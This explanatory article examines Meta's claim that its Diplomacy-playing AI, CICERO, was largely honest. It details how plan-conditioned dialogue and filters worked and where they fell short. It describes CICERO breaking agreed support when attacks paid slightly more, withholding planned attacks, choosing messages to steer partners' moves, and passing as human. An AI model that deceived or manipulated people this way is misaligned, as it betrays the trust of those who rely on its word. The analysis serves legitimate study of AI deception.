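# Meta's claim that its Diplomacy-playing AI, CICERO, was largely honest and helpful

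## What is CICERO, and what did Meta say about its honesty?

CICERO is a computer program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with human players in ordinary English. Researchers at Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced it on 22 November 2022 and published an article about it in *Science* the same day, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022). They reported that CICERO was the first program to reach human level in the full game, including conversation, and that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

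Diplomacy has a reputation for broken promises, so a program that won without lying would be a surprise. Critics soon disputed Meta's claim that CICERO was largely honest and helpful. The most prominent criticism came from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which accused CICERO of planned deception. Whether the accusation refutes the claim depends a good deal on what was claimed, and the people who spoke for CICERO did not all claim the same thing.

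### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one of the European powers of 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. A player with more centres than units may build new armies or fleets, and a player with fewer must disband some. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, but few games get that far. Most end in an agreed draw or at a fixed date, and a formula then divides the points.

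In the spring and autumn turns of each game year, players first exchange private, one-to-one messages, so France doesn't see what England tells Germany. They can discuss anything, including the orders they plan to give, a truce, an alliance against a neighbour, or whether Russia is reliable, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. All seven players then submit their orders, which take effect at the same time.

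Players need to talk because of how attacks work. A unit can hold its ground, move to an adjacent region, or support another unit in holding or moving. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. One unit moving alone against another normally fails, because equal strength produces a standoff. An attacker needs more support than the defender, and the supporting unit may belong to another player. If England wants to push a German army out of Belgium, a neighboring French army could provide the support it needs. France then has to decide, before seeing England's orders, whether to believe what England offered in return.

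A lie therefore stays hidden until the liar benefits from it. In Diplomacy, a stab, or backstab, is an attack on someone who had reason to expect cooperation. Meta's own beginners' guide, on the CICERO website, warns that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". But the victim sees the stab as soon as the orders take effect, and the attacker may need the victim's help two turns later. Noam Brown, a lead author on the *Science* article, said on launch day in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that beginners take Diplomacy for a game about deception, while experienced players call it "a game about trust". Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, said that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless", in a remark quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. An occasional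 stab is thus compatible with expert play, and a winning record alone doesn't show whether a player was honest.

### The program and its test

CICERO combines a dialogue model with a planning module. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It learned English from internet text, and it learned how Diplomacy players talk from 40,408 games, containing nearly 13 million messages, that people played on webDiplomacy.net. The planning module predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chooses CICERO's moves.

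The planning module gives the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. The dialogue model, which the team had trained to follow such plans, then writes a message to match. For example, given an intent in which CICERO moves into Bulgaria with its partner's support, it might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" A series of filters then discards drafts that are nonsensical, conflict with the intent or would be strategically foolish to send. The honesty claim rests on this connection between plan and message, because a language model trained only to imitate human players would have no plan that its messages could match or misrepresent.

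From 19 August to 13 October 2022, the team entered CICERO in 40 games of an online "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games finished within two hours. Over 72 hours of play, CICERO faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game.

The games stopped at the end of game year 1908. Players shared each game's points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held, so larger positions earned disproportionately more. An even split among the seven players would give each 14.3%. CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, came second among the 19 who played five or more, and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

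The setting matters for a claim about honesty because players could not see one another's usernames during a game. Someone CICERO had betrayed in one game therefore had no way to recognise it in a later one. A betrayal could still lose CICERO an ally for the rest of that game, but it could not damage CICERO's reputation across the league.

The opponents also did not know that one of the seven players was a program. The site tells its users in general terms that it takes part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell the players in these games about CICERO until the research was over. They withheld this because, in an earlier experiment with a version of the game without dialogue, several players had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. No message during the 40 games showed that a player believed an AI was taking part, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat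 after a game. So most of the players falsely believed that CICERO was human, and the researchers had arranged for them to believe it. The honesty claim concerns what CICERO told people about moves on the board, not whether they knew it was a program.

### The claims, from the mildest to the boldest

The phrase "largely honest and helpful" comes from a single sentence in the discussion section of the *Science* article, where the authors observe that CICERO reached human level even though dishonesty is commonplace in Diplomacy. They attach no figure to "largely". An earlier passage suggests that by "honest" they meant that a message agrees with CICERO's plan. CICERO's messages are conditioned on the move it intends to play in the current turn, which they write "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". They also note there that a message true to the plan may reveal to an opponent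 which of their territories CICERO is about to attack. Shortly after the "largely honest" sentence, they concede that CICERO occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans". Taken together, the authors' claim is fairly modest: most of CICERO's messages matched its plan for the current turn.

Mike Lewis, one of the article's four corresponding authors, made a stronger claim on Twitter on launch day. Lewis wrote that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages, not "largely" all as in the article, "correspond to actions it currently plans to take". The article reports some messages that contradicted the plan, so "all" can only describe the team's aim. But Lewis was more open than the sentence in *Science* about what might happen after a message was sent. The tweet continues, "However, sometimes it changes its mind…"

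People quoting Lewis tend to drop those qualifications. Park and colleagues give Lewis's first sentence in their list of references, but in their main text they report the claim that CICERO *would* "never intentionally backstab" its allies, without "designed to" or any mention of changes of mind. *We need to talk about Cicero* does quote the second sentence, and reads the trailing dots as a hint that the team knew how much a change of mind could excuse, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The wording alone supports only the narrower reading that Lewis claimed CICERO was sincere when it sent a message and disclaimed anything beyond that. The team said the same on Reddit on 8 December 2022, when its account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO may change its mind but "does not intentionally lie".

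The CICERO website, which Meta opened with the launch, has a short video titled "Using honesty as a tactic". Its caption says that two members of the project discuss "CICERO's strength as a Diplomacy player through its use of honesty". This wording drops the earlier hedge and presents honesty as a reason CICERO wins, rather than as a restriction on the program. "Tactic" is an odd word for honesty, because players use a tactic when it helps them.

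One of the two people in the video is Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion and a co-author of the *Science* article. He made the boldest version of the claim in early 2023, in comments for Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said that one of the project's most interesting findings was that "Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie". He added that the language model had to overcome all the human lying in its training data to become good, much as the best human players learn that lies are a poor strategy.

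Goff also said that as CICERO became more truthful, it grew more likely to reveal a coming attack to its target, but its results still improved. Drawing on personal experience of the game, Goff explained that someone who admits to attacking you is easier to believe when they promise not to. Goff added that CICERO did learn not to volunteer information, but when asked a specific question, "it would usually give an honest answer".

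This is a causal claim, and Goff gave Vice no numbers to support it. The Popular Science article offers some support. Its reporter writes that early versions of the bot were "more outright deceptive" and did quite poorly, and that performance improved a lot once the researchers added filters to make it lie less. But this is the reporter's paraphrase, and CICERO's filters also removed nonsense and strategic blunders, which would have raised its score whether or not honesty helped. Goff's suggestion that CICERO "learnt" honesty also fits rather poorly with the *Science* article, which describes the researchers imposing honesty on the dialogue through the planning module.

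Meta's main announcement, however, a long post titled *CICERO* published on its AI site on 22 November 2022, never uses the words "honest" or "honesty". The closest phrase is "consistency with our intents", which the post gives as one purpose of the message filters. It uses the language of persuasion instead. Its full title describes an agent that "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people", and the text says that CICERO can deduce that it will need a certain player later in the game and "craft a strategy to win that person's favor".

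The post acknowledges that CICERO's dialogue can be inconsistent, and gives an example in which CICERO, playing Austria, asks Italy to move to Venice and then contradicts itself. It presents this as a problem for CICERO rather than for Italy, because such messages "can undermine its objectives". Meta's short newsroom notice, *CICERO*, doesn't mention honesty either, and the project page refers only to "building trust". The claim that CICERO was honest came primarily from the researchers, and reached the public through a journal article, a few social media posts, a video caption and some interviews.

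### What the press made of it

Reporters working from much the same material wrote opposite headlines. Vice, one of the more trusting outlets, reported that CICERO's creators had deliberately removed the ability to lie, that "Cicero does not lie", and that the designers had made it "totally honest". The article quoted Goff saying "usually", but the reporter dropped that qualifier when writing in their own words. The same article explains, with no apparent concern, that CICERO might encourage France to attack Germany to draw German troops to the French border before launching its own assault.

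The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, written by a university AI researcher soon after the launch, claims more than the *Science* article does. It calls CICERO "almost entirely honest", which is a fair paraphrase of "largely", but it also says that human players often renege on their deals and that CICERO does not: "It always plays straight." The *Science* article claims that CICERO's messages match its current plan, not that it keeps its agreements. The researcher even bases advice on the stronger claim, suggesting that anyone who knew CICERO would never betray them could easily take advantage. Following that advice could backfire against a program that changes its plans.

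Other outlets emphasized trickery in their headlines. Popular Science's headline included "can use deceit", and Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* repeated much of the Popular Science article. Ars Technica's headline, which Slashdot also ran as *Meta Researchers Create AI That Masters Diplomacy, Tricking Human Players*, doesn't make clear whether CICERO tricked players in negotiations or by passing for a person. The news report in *Science*, which the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies reposted as *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), differs from Vice's coverage in saying that "On its own, the agent learned to balance deception and honesty."

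In that report, Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs at the university, also raised a more practical objection. He noted that Diplomacy experts had rated about 10% of CICERO's messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the state of the game. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," Gratch said. The experts were rating drafts before filtering, so the share among messages that players actually received was presumably lower. Still, Gratch had noticed that a message can misstate CICERO's plan by mistake rather than by strategy, which tends to get lost in the argument about lying.

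Brown gave the most careful description in any of the coverage, in the Popular Science article with "deceit" in its headline. "Deception exists on a spectrum, and we're filtering out the most extreme forms," he said, adding that in some situations "the bot will strategically leave out information". The reporter explains that when CICERO is planning to attack a player, it leaves the attack out of what it tells them. So on launch day, a lead author acknowledged that filtering had reduced CICERO's deception but not eliminated it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made a similar distinction in *On the Diplomacy AI*, writing that the program was built not to mislead players on purpose but would still go back on its word.

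### Three questions under one word

"Honest" has several meanings in these statements. Park and colleagues distinguish two when they write that an honest commitment must be honest when a player makes it and that the player must then uphold it. Their definition of deception, the systematic inducement of false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth, adds a third, because it concerns what the listener is led to believe.

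Suppose CICERO is playing England and writes to France that it will support a French move into Belgium.

- *Did the message match CICERO's plan at the moment of sending?* If the intent at that moment included the support, the message was sincere when sent. The *Science* article and Lewis's tweet are about this and very little else.
- *Did CICERO then keep to the plan?* A message from Germany might arrive a minute later and lead the planning module to a better move. If the English unit then does something else, CICERO has broken a commitment that was sincere when it made it. Lewis said openly that such changes happen. The writer in The Conversation said they do not.
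- *Did the other player end up with a false belief?* France did, in this case, having counted on help that never came. But CICERO could also mislead France without a single false message or broken promise, by chatting about a joint campaign against Germany while preparing a landing at Brest. And a false message may mislead nobody. Goff told Vice that players put no trust at all in what an attacker tells them about tactics.

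Each question also requires different evidence. The orders in a game record show whether a player kept a promise. They don't show what the planning module had planned when CICERO made the promise, which requires CICERO's intents, and they are a poor guide to what the other player believed.

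## How was CICERO made to say what it planned to do?

A language model trained to imitate Diplomacy players learns to imitate their lies too. Players write "I won't attack" both when they mean it and when they are about to attack, so a model that copies their messages will learn to write it in both situations.

Giving the model a plan isn't enough, because it must first learn how messages relate to plans. Every message it learns from therefore needs a plan attached, but the webDiplomacy records contain only what players wrote and what they ordered. Treating the orders as the plan would be unreliable. As Alexander Miller, who co-wrote the *Science* article, explained in the SuperDataScience Podcast's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023), "the move that they made is not necessarily what their plan was". The sender may have been lying, or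 may have changed plans after a later conversation.

An example from the *Science* article shows why the lies matter. England asks France whether the English fleet in the North Sea should support the French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England answers, "Alright i'll support you in". In the article England is sincere, but suppose England had instead sent the fleet into Belgium as the French army left. A model trained on that reply paired with those orders would learn that a player who plans to seize Belgium promises support. If the planning module later gave it a plan to seize Belgium, it would write the same false promise. The team therefore needed to label each message with the moves it implied, whatever its sender went on to do.

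### Finding the probable lies

The labels came from another language model, the intent model, which predicts players' orders from their conversations. An intent model trained on every turn would learn that players sometimes attack after promising not to, and would predict some of those attacks. The team wanted one that predicted players would do what they said, so they trained it only on turns in which the players had probably been truthful.

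Nobody had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy records. Bakhtin and colleagues got around this by looking for turns that would leave someone with a reason to complain. They took a dialogue model trained without plans and calculated how likely it was to begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". This gave each turn a lie score:

L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max over i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ), summed over every m in M

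Here sₜ is the state of the game at turn t, Dₜ is that turn's dialogue, and M is the list of accusing messages. P is the model's probability that player i would send accusation m to player j at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see the orders. The sum gives the total probability of an accusation from one player to another, and the maximum takes the highest total across all pairs of players. The team then discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores, which left the truthful subset.

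This method needs no hand-labelled lies, and it can catch a lie even when the victim kept quiet, because it uses only the probability of a complaint. It is also rough, since an honest change of plans can look just like a lie to the player left without support, and a lie that the victim had no reason to notice will score low. The 5% is a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie, and Bakhtin and colleagues report no test of the score against known lies.

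### Turning messages into moves

The intent model then labelled every message in the training data with moves for its sender and recipient. The team defined a message's intent as the moves the two players would most likely make if neither said anything more. To approximate this, they hid the rest of the conversation from the model and inserted two invented messages, in which each player told the other "I've entered those orders." The model would then treat any moves proposed in the real message as agreed.

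In the Belgium conversation, the intent model gives England's opening question a label in which the North Sea fleet supports the French army and the army stays in Belgium. France rejects that idea in its reply, but the model labels the question without using the reply. It gives England's last message a different label, in which the fleet supports the army's move to Holland. That label should be the same even if England is lying, because the model works from the conversation, without the orders that England submits at the end of the turn.

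To test the labels, team members wrote down the orders implied by 194 messages. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" implies an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. The team then counted how often the intent model's predictions included those orders. The predictions of a basic version included them 77% of the time. Starting from a model that had already learned Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented messages of agreement raised it to 93%, and training on the truthful subset raised it to 97%.

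Using the lie score to throw out suspected liars thus accounts for the last four percentage points, or about eight messages out of 194. It might have made more difference if added earlier, when there were more mistakes left to correct. But most of the improvement came from teaching the model to follow Diplomacy conversations and to treat proposals as settled.

### Writing from a plan

The dialogue model learned to write human messages from the board, the conversation and these labels. The team kept the suspected lies in its training data, since a lie with the right label is still a good example. When England's false promise is paired with an order to support France, the model learns how a player who means to support France would say so.

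A formula in the article's supplement makes the division of labour clearer:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summed over every intent z

In this formula, x is the board and conversation so far, z is the moves being discussed, and y is the next message. P(z | x) describes which moves people choose to talk about, including the false plans that liars present. P(y | x, z) describes how people put the chosen moves into words, and this is all the dialogue model learns. During a game, the planning module chooses the moves. For CICERO's own units in the current turn, it supplies the orders that CICERO actually intends to give.

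If CICERO were England in the Belgium conversation and planned to support the French army, the planning module would pass that order to the dialogue model, which could then write "Alright, I'll support you in". If CICERO planned to take Belgium for itself, the dialogue model would receive that order instead and should be unlikely to promise support.

The article illustrates live play with a different conversation. England proposes a "bounce" in the English Channel, a deliberate standoff that keeps both players out. France declines because its fleet has to guard the Mid-Atlantic against Italy. The planning module then supplies a move from London to the North Sea, and the dialogue model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

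The planning module considers a range of possible moves for the other players but chooses a single set of orders for CICERO. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it this way "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior", since a program with two possible plans could describe one and carry out the other. CICERO recalculates its orders every time it sends or receives a message, so its plan may change from one message to the next.

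### What "helpful" meant

An intent also contains a move for the player CICERO is addressing, and the planning module has more freedom in choosing this move. It considers only plausible moves, meaning those at least a tenth as likely as the player's most likely move. For example, if France's most likely move is to hold its position, with a 40% chance, a move with a 4% chance meets this threshold. A move must meet the threshold in both the planning module's own predictions and those of a model trained to predict which moves people would bring up at that point in a conversation. The planning module then picks the qualifying move with the best expected result for CICERO.

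The planning module's predictions favour both moves that would benefit the other player and moves that player already seems inclined to make. CICERO can therefore suggest a good idea that France hasn't thought of. MetaAI_Official presumably meant this when it said on Reddit that CICERO makes plans for other players "that could benefit them".

"Could" is accurate, because a move can qualify simply by being one that France is likely to play. CICERO chooses among the qualifying moves by its own interests alone, and the planning module calculates those interests by assuming that CICERO will carry out its own orders. If those orders include a landing at Brest, the best French move for CICERO may be a plausible one that leaves Brest undefended. The player who received that suggestion would be unlikely to call it helpful. The rule mostly stops CICERO from proposing moves that the other player would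 see no reason to accept, and those proposals would have done CICERO little good anyway.

### How closely the messages followed the plan

Changing the intent changes the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model, playing England, three different plans for the same position. When the plan was to convoy an army from Edinburgh to Belgium with French help, the model asked France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the plan was to help France take Belgium, it offered England's support.

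In a more systematic test, two expert Diplomacy players rated messages generated for 126 situations from human games. The messages came from CICERO's dialogue model, a version given the board but no intents, and a plain language model given only the conversation. None of the messages had been through CICERO's filters.

| Version | Fitted the plan | Fitted the state of the game | Notably high quality |
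|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 76.2% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| With the board | 83.3% | 84.1% | 29.4% |
| With the board and intents (CICERO) | 92.9% | 87.3% | 37.3% |

Of the plain model's 126 messages, 30 didn't fit the plan. The number fell to 21 when the model was given the board state and to 9 when it was also given the intents, so adding the intents removed more than half of the remaining failures. Both raters had co-written the article, and they had picked the situations themselves for being interesting. But they didn't know which version had produced which message, which limits how far they could have favoured CICERO.

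The plain model scored surprisingly high for a program that had no access to the plan. Many Diplomacy messages are probably vague or friendly enough to fit almost any plan, and sometimes the conversation makes the next move obvious. Part of CICERO's 92.9% therefore reflects how easy it is to avoid contradicting the plan.

The control is likely to be weakest when CICERO plans to attack the player it is talking to. Players rarely warn their victims of an attack, so the dialogue model's training data had few examples of how to write from such a plan. The labelling method probably worsens this shortage, because a message denying an attack gets a peaceful label. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes fell outside the range of the dialogue model's training. They don't report separate ratings for friendly and hostile plans, although a false message would do the most harm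 when the plan is hostile.

The ratings can't show whether the intents helped CICERO win. MetaAI_Official explained on Reddit that the team never entered a version without intents in games against people, because they expected it to frustrate the other players and reveal that it was an AI.

### Catching messages that strayed from the plan

Since the dialogue model's drafts sometimes did not match its intent, the team checked them before CICERO sent them. It trained sixteen classifiers to detect nonsense by having them tell real human messages from ones a program had altered, for example by replacing Paris with Picardy. One classifier specialised in words such as "can't" and "won't", where a small error can make a true statement about CICERO's plans false. CICERO discarded any draft that at least one classifier flagged. Together, the classifiers rejected 53% of drafts in the league games,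 and they caught 83% of the nonsense in a test on 362 messages.

The intent-correspondence filter checked more directly for messages that contradicted CICERO's plans. It used a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation to estimate the probability of CICERO's intended orders with and without the draft message. If the draft lowered that probability by more than 0.005, CICERO did not send it. For example, if CICERO plans to move into Belgium and the draft reads "I'll stay out of Belgium", adding the draft to the conversation should make the move look less likely, and the filter should reject it.

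Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 1,013 messages that an early version of CICERO had produced in five games against people. Experts had found that 20 of them, or 2%, contradicted their intents. That is well below the 7% of messages that failed to fit the plan in the earlier ratings, perhaps because ordinary games contain more routine messages than situations chosen for their interest. The filter caught 65% of the contradictions, which is 13 of the 20. It also rejected 24% of the other 993 messages, or about 238. That leaves around 760 messages, of which 7, or 0.9%, contradicted the plan. (The main article gives the 24% as a share of all messages, which leads to nearly the same result.)

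CICERO sent about 130 messages a game, so 0.9% would mean roughly one contradictory message per game. But the estimate is based on only 20 contradictions, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that the filter catches runs from about 43% to 82%. The team also used these same messages to choose the threshold, which tends to make a filter look better than it will be on new messages.

In the league games, the filter rejected about 19% of the drafts it checked, far more than the share likely to have contained contradictions. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the filter's rejections in five games that CICERO played against itself and found that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions. Many were "generic waffle", and the expert thought the dialogue was better without them. The expert found no blocked contradiction that would have helped CICERO, which suggests that the contradictions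 were mistakes rather than useful lies. A separate filter was meant to protect CICERO's strategy by rejecting messages likely to lower its score, and could reject a message for being true.

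## What could CICERO still do under this design?

If every control had worked perfectly, each message would have matched CICERO's plan for the current turn. CICERO could still have dropped that plan a minute later, promised to help next year without ever having planned to, kept quiet about an attack, or made up facts about itself. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits as shortcomings. Others follow from their technical description, but the researchers don't discuss what those limits mean for honesty.

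### Changing the plan

CICERO recalculates its orders with every message and plays the latest ones at the end of the turn. Meta AI (2022) presented this as a strength in its launch post, describing plans that CICERO "develops and revises over time to better negotiate".

CICERO's ability to change its plans in response to other players' messages is often a strength. In one of the *Science* article's examples, CICERO is playing France and offers to end a long fight with England so that England can attack Russia and France can attack Italy. If England agrees and asks the French fleet to pull back to the North Atlantic, CICERO does so and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh instead. Few players would call that a betrayal, since England had turned the offer down.

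The harder case is a better opportunity that appears after the other player has accepted. CICERO chooses the set of orders, a, with the highest total of

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the share of the game's points CICERO can expect if it plays a, given its predictions of the other players' moves. An average player's share is 0.143. The second part uses τ(a), the probability that a human in CICERO's position would play a after the same conversations. People who have just promised support usually give it, so this part favours moves that fit what CICERO has said.

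Suppose CICERO has agreed to support France and then finds a profitable attack on France. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Move | Expected score | Likelihood given the dialogue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support France, as discussed | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.1993 |
| Attack France, if worth 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.02 | 0.2033 |
| Attack France, if worth 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.02 | 0.1983 |

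CICERO attacks if the attack is worth 0.215 but keeps the agreement if the attack is worth 0.210. The two moves break even when the attack is worth about 0.211, so CICERO keeps the agreement only if attacking would gain it no more than about 1.1% of the game's points. This threshold rises slowly as the attack becomes more out of character, because it depends on the logarithm of how much less likely the attack is than the promised move. Even an attack a thousand times less likely would need an advantage of only about 0.021.

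Bakhtin and colleagues similarly write that CICERO preferred consistency with the dialogue when several moves had similar predicted values. They gave the dialogue more weight when predicting other players' moves, so CICERO generally expected other people to follow their conversations more closely than it followed its own. For those predictions, the corresponding number ranged from 0.001 to 0.3 before an adjustment for the uncertainty of the position. They deliberately used a smaller number for CICERO's own moves, which left it "more leeway to deviate" when the most human-like move was a poor one.

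The rule doesn't represent promises. The model that supplies τ was trained on webDiplomacy games. The supplement doesn't mention restricting that data to the truthful subset, so it presumably included players who broke their word as well as players who kept it. The rule penalises a stab less in positions where people often stab. The score estimate comes from a model whose input includes the board and recent orders but none of the conversations. If the other players' predicted moves are the same, it gives an attack on France the same value whether CICERO has just promised France peace or has never written to it.

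The paper lists a related limitation, which is that CICERO "did not model how its dialogue might affect the relationship with other ..." over the course of a game. The paper presents this as a missed strategic opportunity, but it also matters for honesty, because experienced players keep promises largely to preserve trust for later turns. CICERO chose its moves without considering that reason, except to the extent that the board reflected it.

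This limitation is hard to reconcile with Meta AI's claim that CICERO can work to win the favour of a player it will need later, but both may be partly true. The score estimate takes likely future cooperation into account, and the dialogue model imitates people who court allies. CICERO could therefore talk like someone cultivating an ally without ever calculating how its words would affect the alliance.

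CICERO also had no reliable way to tell a partner that its plan had changed. A separate model decided whether to write to each player, based on the board and the conversation but not on CICERO's intent. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead CICERO to say too little. They added a rule that made it try to message a player whenever its initial plan for the turn involved cooperating with them, for example by supporting one of their units. They describe no such rule for when CICERO later abandoned a plan to cooperate. If France wrote again, CICERO's reply was supposed to fit the new plan, but otherwise France might learn of the change only when the orders took effect.

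The team's public answers are consistent with this design. On Reddit, the team denied that CICERO lies intentionally, and Goff said it "lied" only by accident. Miller told the SuperDataScience Podcast that "it doesn't really lie, not intentionally". That is a reasonable description for moves in the current turn, because the planning module could not choose one move and announce another. But CICERO could still change its plan later, and a player could lose Belgium as a result.

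### Promises about later turns

An intent also lists moves for later turns, up to and including the next one in which units can move. In spring, that is the autumn of the same year, and in autumn, the following spring. These later moves came from the model that predicts which moves people would bring up in a conversation, not from the planning module. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the future board was too uncertain for the best choice to matter much, and that this approach saved time.

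CICERO's assurances about the future had a weaker basis than its statements about the current turn, though Meta's paper doesn't discuss this consequence for honesty. The imitating model learned from labels on human messages, which recorded even a false promise as a plan. If players in a certain position often promise help they don't intend to give, the model would learn to predict the promise. A message offering help next spring could therefore match CICERO's intent perfectly while reflecting only what people tend to say.

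The intent-correspondence filter offered no protection here, because it compared messages only with CICERO's orders for the current turn. The next spring, the planning module calculated new orders from the new board. An earlier promise could influence those orders only as part of the conversation history, through the same small term in the rule for choosing moves.

One of the article's examples of successful coordination includes an assurance of this kind. CICERO, playing Austria in a test game against one of the authors, recommends that Italy attack Turkey by sea. Italy likes the idea but says it will need help in 1902, and CICERO replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" Some of that help would fall within the period the intent covers, but any later help would not. If CICERO promised peace for the rest of the game, it would have no moves planned for most of that time.

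### Keeping quiet about an attack

Because the dialogue model wrote from CICERO's real orders, it might tell a victim where an attack was coming. In an example Miller gave on the SuperDataScience Podcast, CICERO has a unit next to two of an opponent's supply centres, and the opponent has a unit that could defend either. The defender has a 50:50 chance of guessing correctly, unless CICERO mentions its target. The supplement to the *Science* article compares this with rock-paper-scissors, in which "one should not honestly reveal that one intends to play Rock".

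The team used a value-based filter to choose among CICERO's draft messages. CICERO drafted eight messages to the same player, and the planning module predicted how the recipient would move after reading each one. It then estimated CICERO's score if CICERO played its intended orders against those moves. If the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO discarded the bottom three and chose at random from the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply in about 15% of cases.

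Suppose, using invented numbers for Miller's example, that CICERO expects a score of 0.22 if it captures the centre and 0.20 if the defender blocks it. A draft that does not reveal the target leaves the defender guessing and is worth 0.21. A draft that names the target is worth 0.20 if the defender believes it. The 0.01 difference is enough to trigger the filter, and CICERO would discard the revealing draft if it was among the bottom three.

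In a test on 127 situations, Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had kept with ones it had rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, a modest improvement on chance. They were judging the messages' quality, not their honesty.

Suppose CICERO plans to attack France by landing an army at Brest. The intent-correspondence filter should reject "I won't go near Brest", and the value-based filter should reject "I'm landing at Brest". But CICERO can still discuss a joint campaign against Germany. If France would respond by moving its armies east, the landing would become more valuable, so the value-based filter would give that draft a high score. The score doesn't depend on whether France accurately understands CICERO's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues write that one purpose of the filtering is to "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to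 the agent".

This was still a weak form of selection. CICERO chose at random among the drafts that survived, so it did not look for the one that would mislead France most effectively. Miller said on the podcast that the team never got the method working well enough to choose which message to send. A friendly draft that made the landing look much less likely should also have failed the intent-correspondence filter.

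However, that second safeguard has a gap when a victim would most need it. If the landing is so unexpected that its estimated probability starts at 0.004, no draft can lower it by the filter's threshold of 0.005, so even a flat denial would pass. The paper doesn't mention this, but it follows from the reported threshold.

### Six conversations at once

In the league games, CICERO might have to talk with six people in one short turn, and each message took 10 to 30 seconds to produce. The team gave every conversation its own machine and used another machine to keep CICERO's orders up to date. A new message from France made the machine writing to France start again, but a message from Germany did not. If every new message had restarted every machine, CICERO might never have finished a message in a busy turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its messages would be "slightly stale" with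 respect to the other conversations.

They present this as a compromise for speed, but it also affects whether a message is sincere when sent. Suppose one machine is writing a promise to support France in Belgium when Germany offers CICERO a better deal. The machine handling the orders switches to an attack on Belgium, and the promise goes out a few seconds later. It matches the plan CICERO had when the machine began writing, but not its current plan. Lewis's statement that all of CICERO's messages correspond to what it "currently plans" would then be false, even though the dialogue model and the filters had worked as intended.

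The supplement describes the machines as operating "wholly independently" of one another. Two of them could therefore work from different plans at the same moment and tell France and Germany different things about the same army. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred. Although the delays were short, the turns were short too, and players often settle their final moves in the last minute.

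### Statements with no plan behind them

When CICERO told Austria what Russia was up to, or explained why it had moved into the English Channel last turn, its intent contained nothing that the message had to match. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that would have covered other players' moves or the tone of a message, but decided against them because such intents would be harder to label in human messages and harder for the planning module to choose. They also worried that the dialogue model would handle unfamiliar combinations badly.

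Meta's paper acknowledges that this design limited CICERO's control over asking questions, giving explanations and strategically revealing information. Explanations matter most after a broken promise. If CICERO attacked France after promising not to and France asked why, CICERO would answer with what players usually say in that situation, though the real reason might be a difference of 0.004 between two totals. One of the classifiers for nonsense specialised in bad justifications, but it had learned to distinguish human explanations from those written by a weaker language model, and it had no access to the calculation behind the move.

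The dialogue model also made claims about things outside the game. WebDiplomacy players chat about their personal lives, earlier games and problems with the website, and the model learned to do the same, though it had no such experiences. The team blocked drafts that contained any of roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". In a sample of 1,330 drafts from the first 15 league games, this check caught 10.

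The phrases came from games CICERO played against itself, so the list was bound to miss things that came up only in games with people. Miller recalled on the SuperDataScience Podcast that CICERO once mentioned a girlfriend. Such remarks don't misrepresent a plan, so they aren't dishonest in the paper's sense, but they could only strengthen the impression that a person was typing.

### Playing as a person

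Bakhtin and colleagues hid CICERO's identity partly to stop players from singling it out and partly to see how well it could pass as human. They told the participants about CICERO afterwards, asked for consent to publish their interactions, and gave them ways to contact the team.

Researchers comparing a program with people have good reason to prevent such targeting. But telling people afterwards couldn't give them a choice about whether to negotiate with a machine, and consenting to publication is not the same as consenting to take part.

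The authors go further in their warning about manipulation than in their main discussion of honesty. They note that a conversational agent may learn to "nudge its conversational partner to achieve a particular objective". They consider CICERO's potential for manipulation limited to plans in a board game, but add that the same technology could help to teach someone a new skill or to defraud them of money. Before anyone uses it in the real world, they call for more research into safeguards, such as requiring bots in commercial or political settings to identify themselves.

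## Do CICERO's games bear the claim out?

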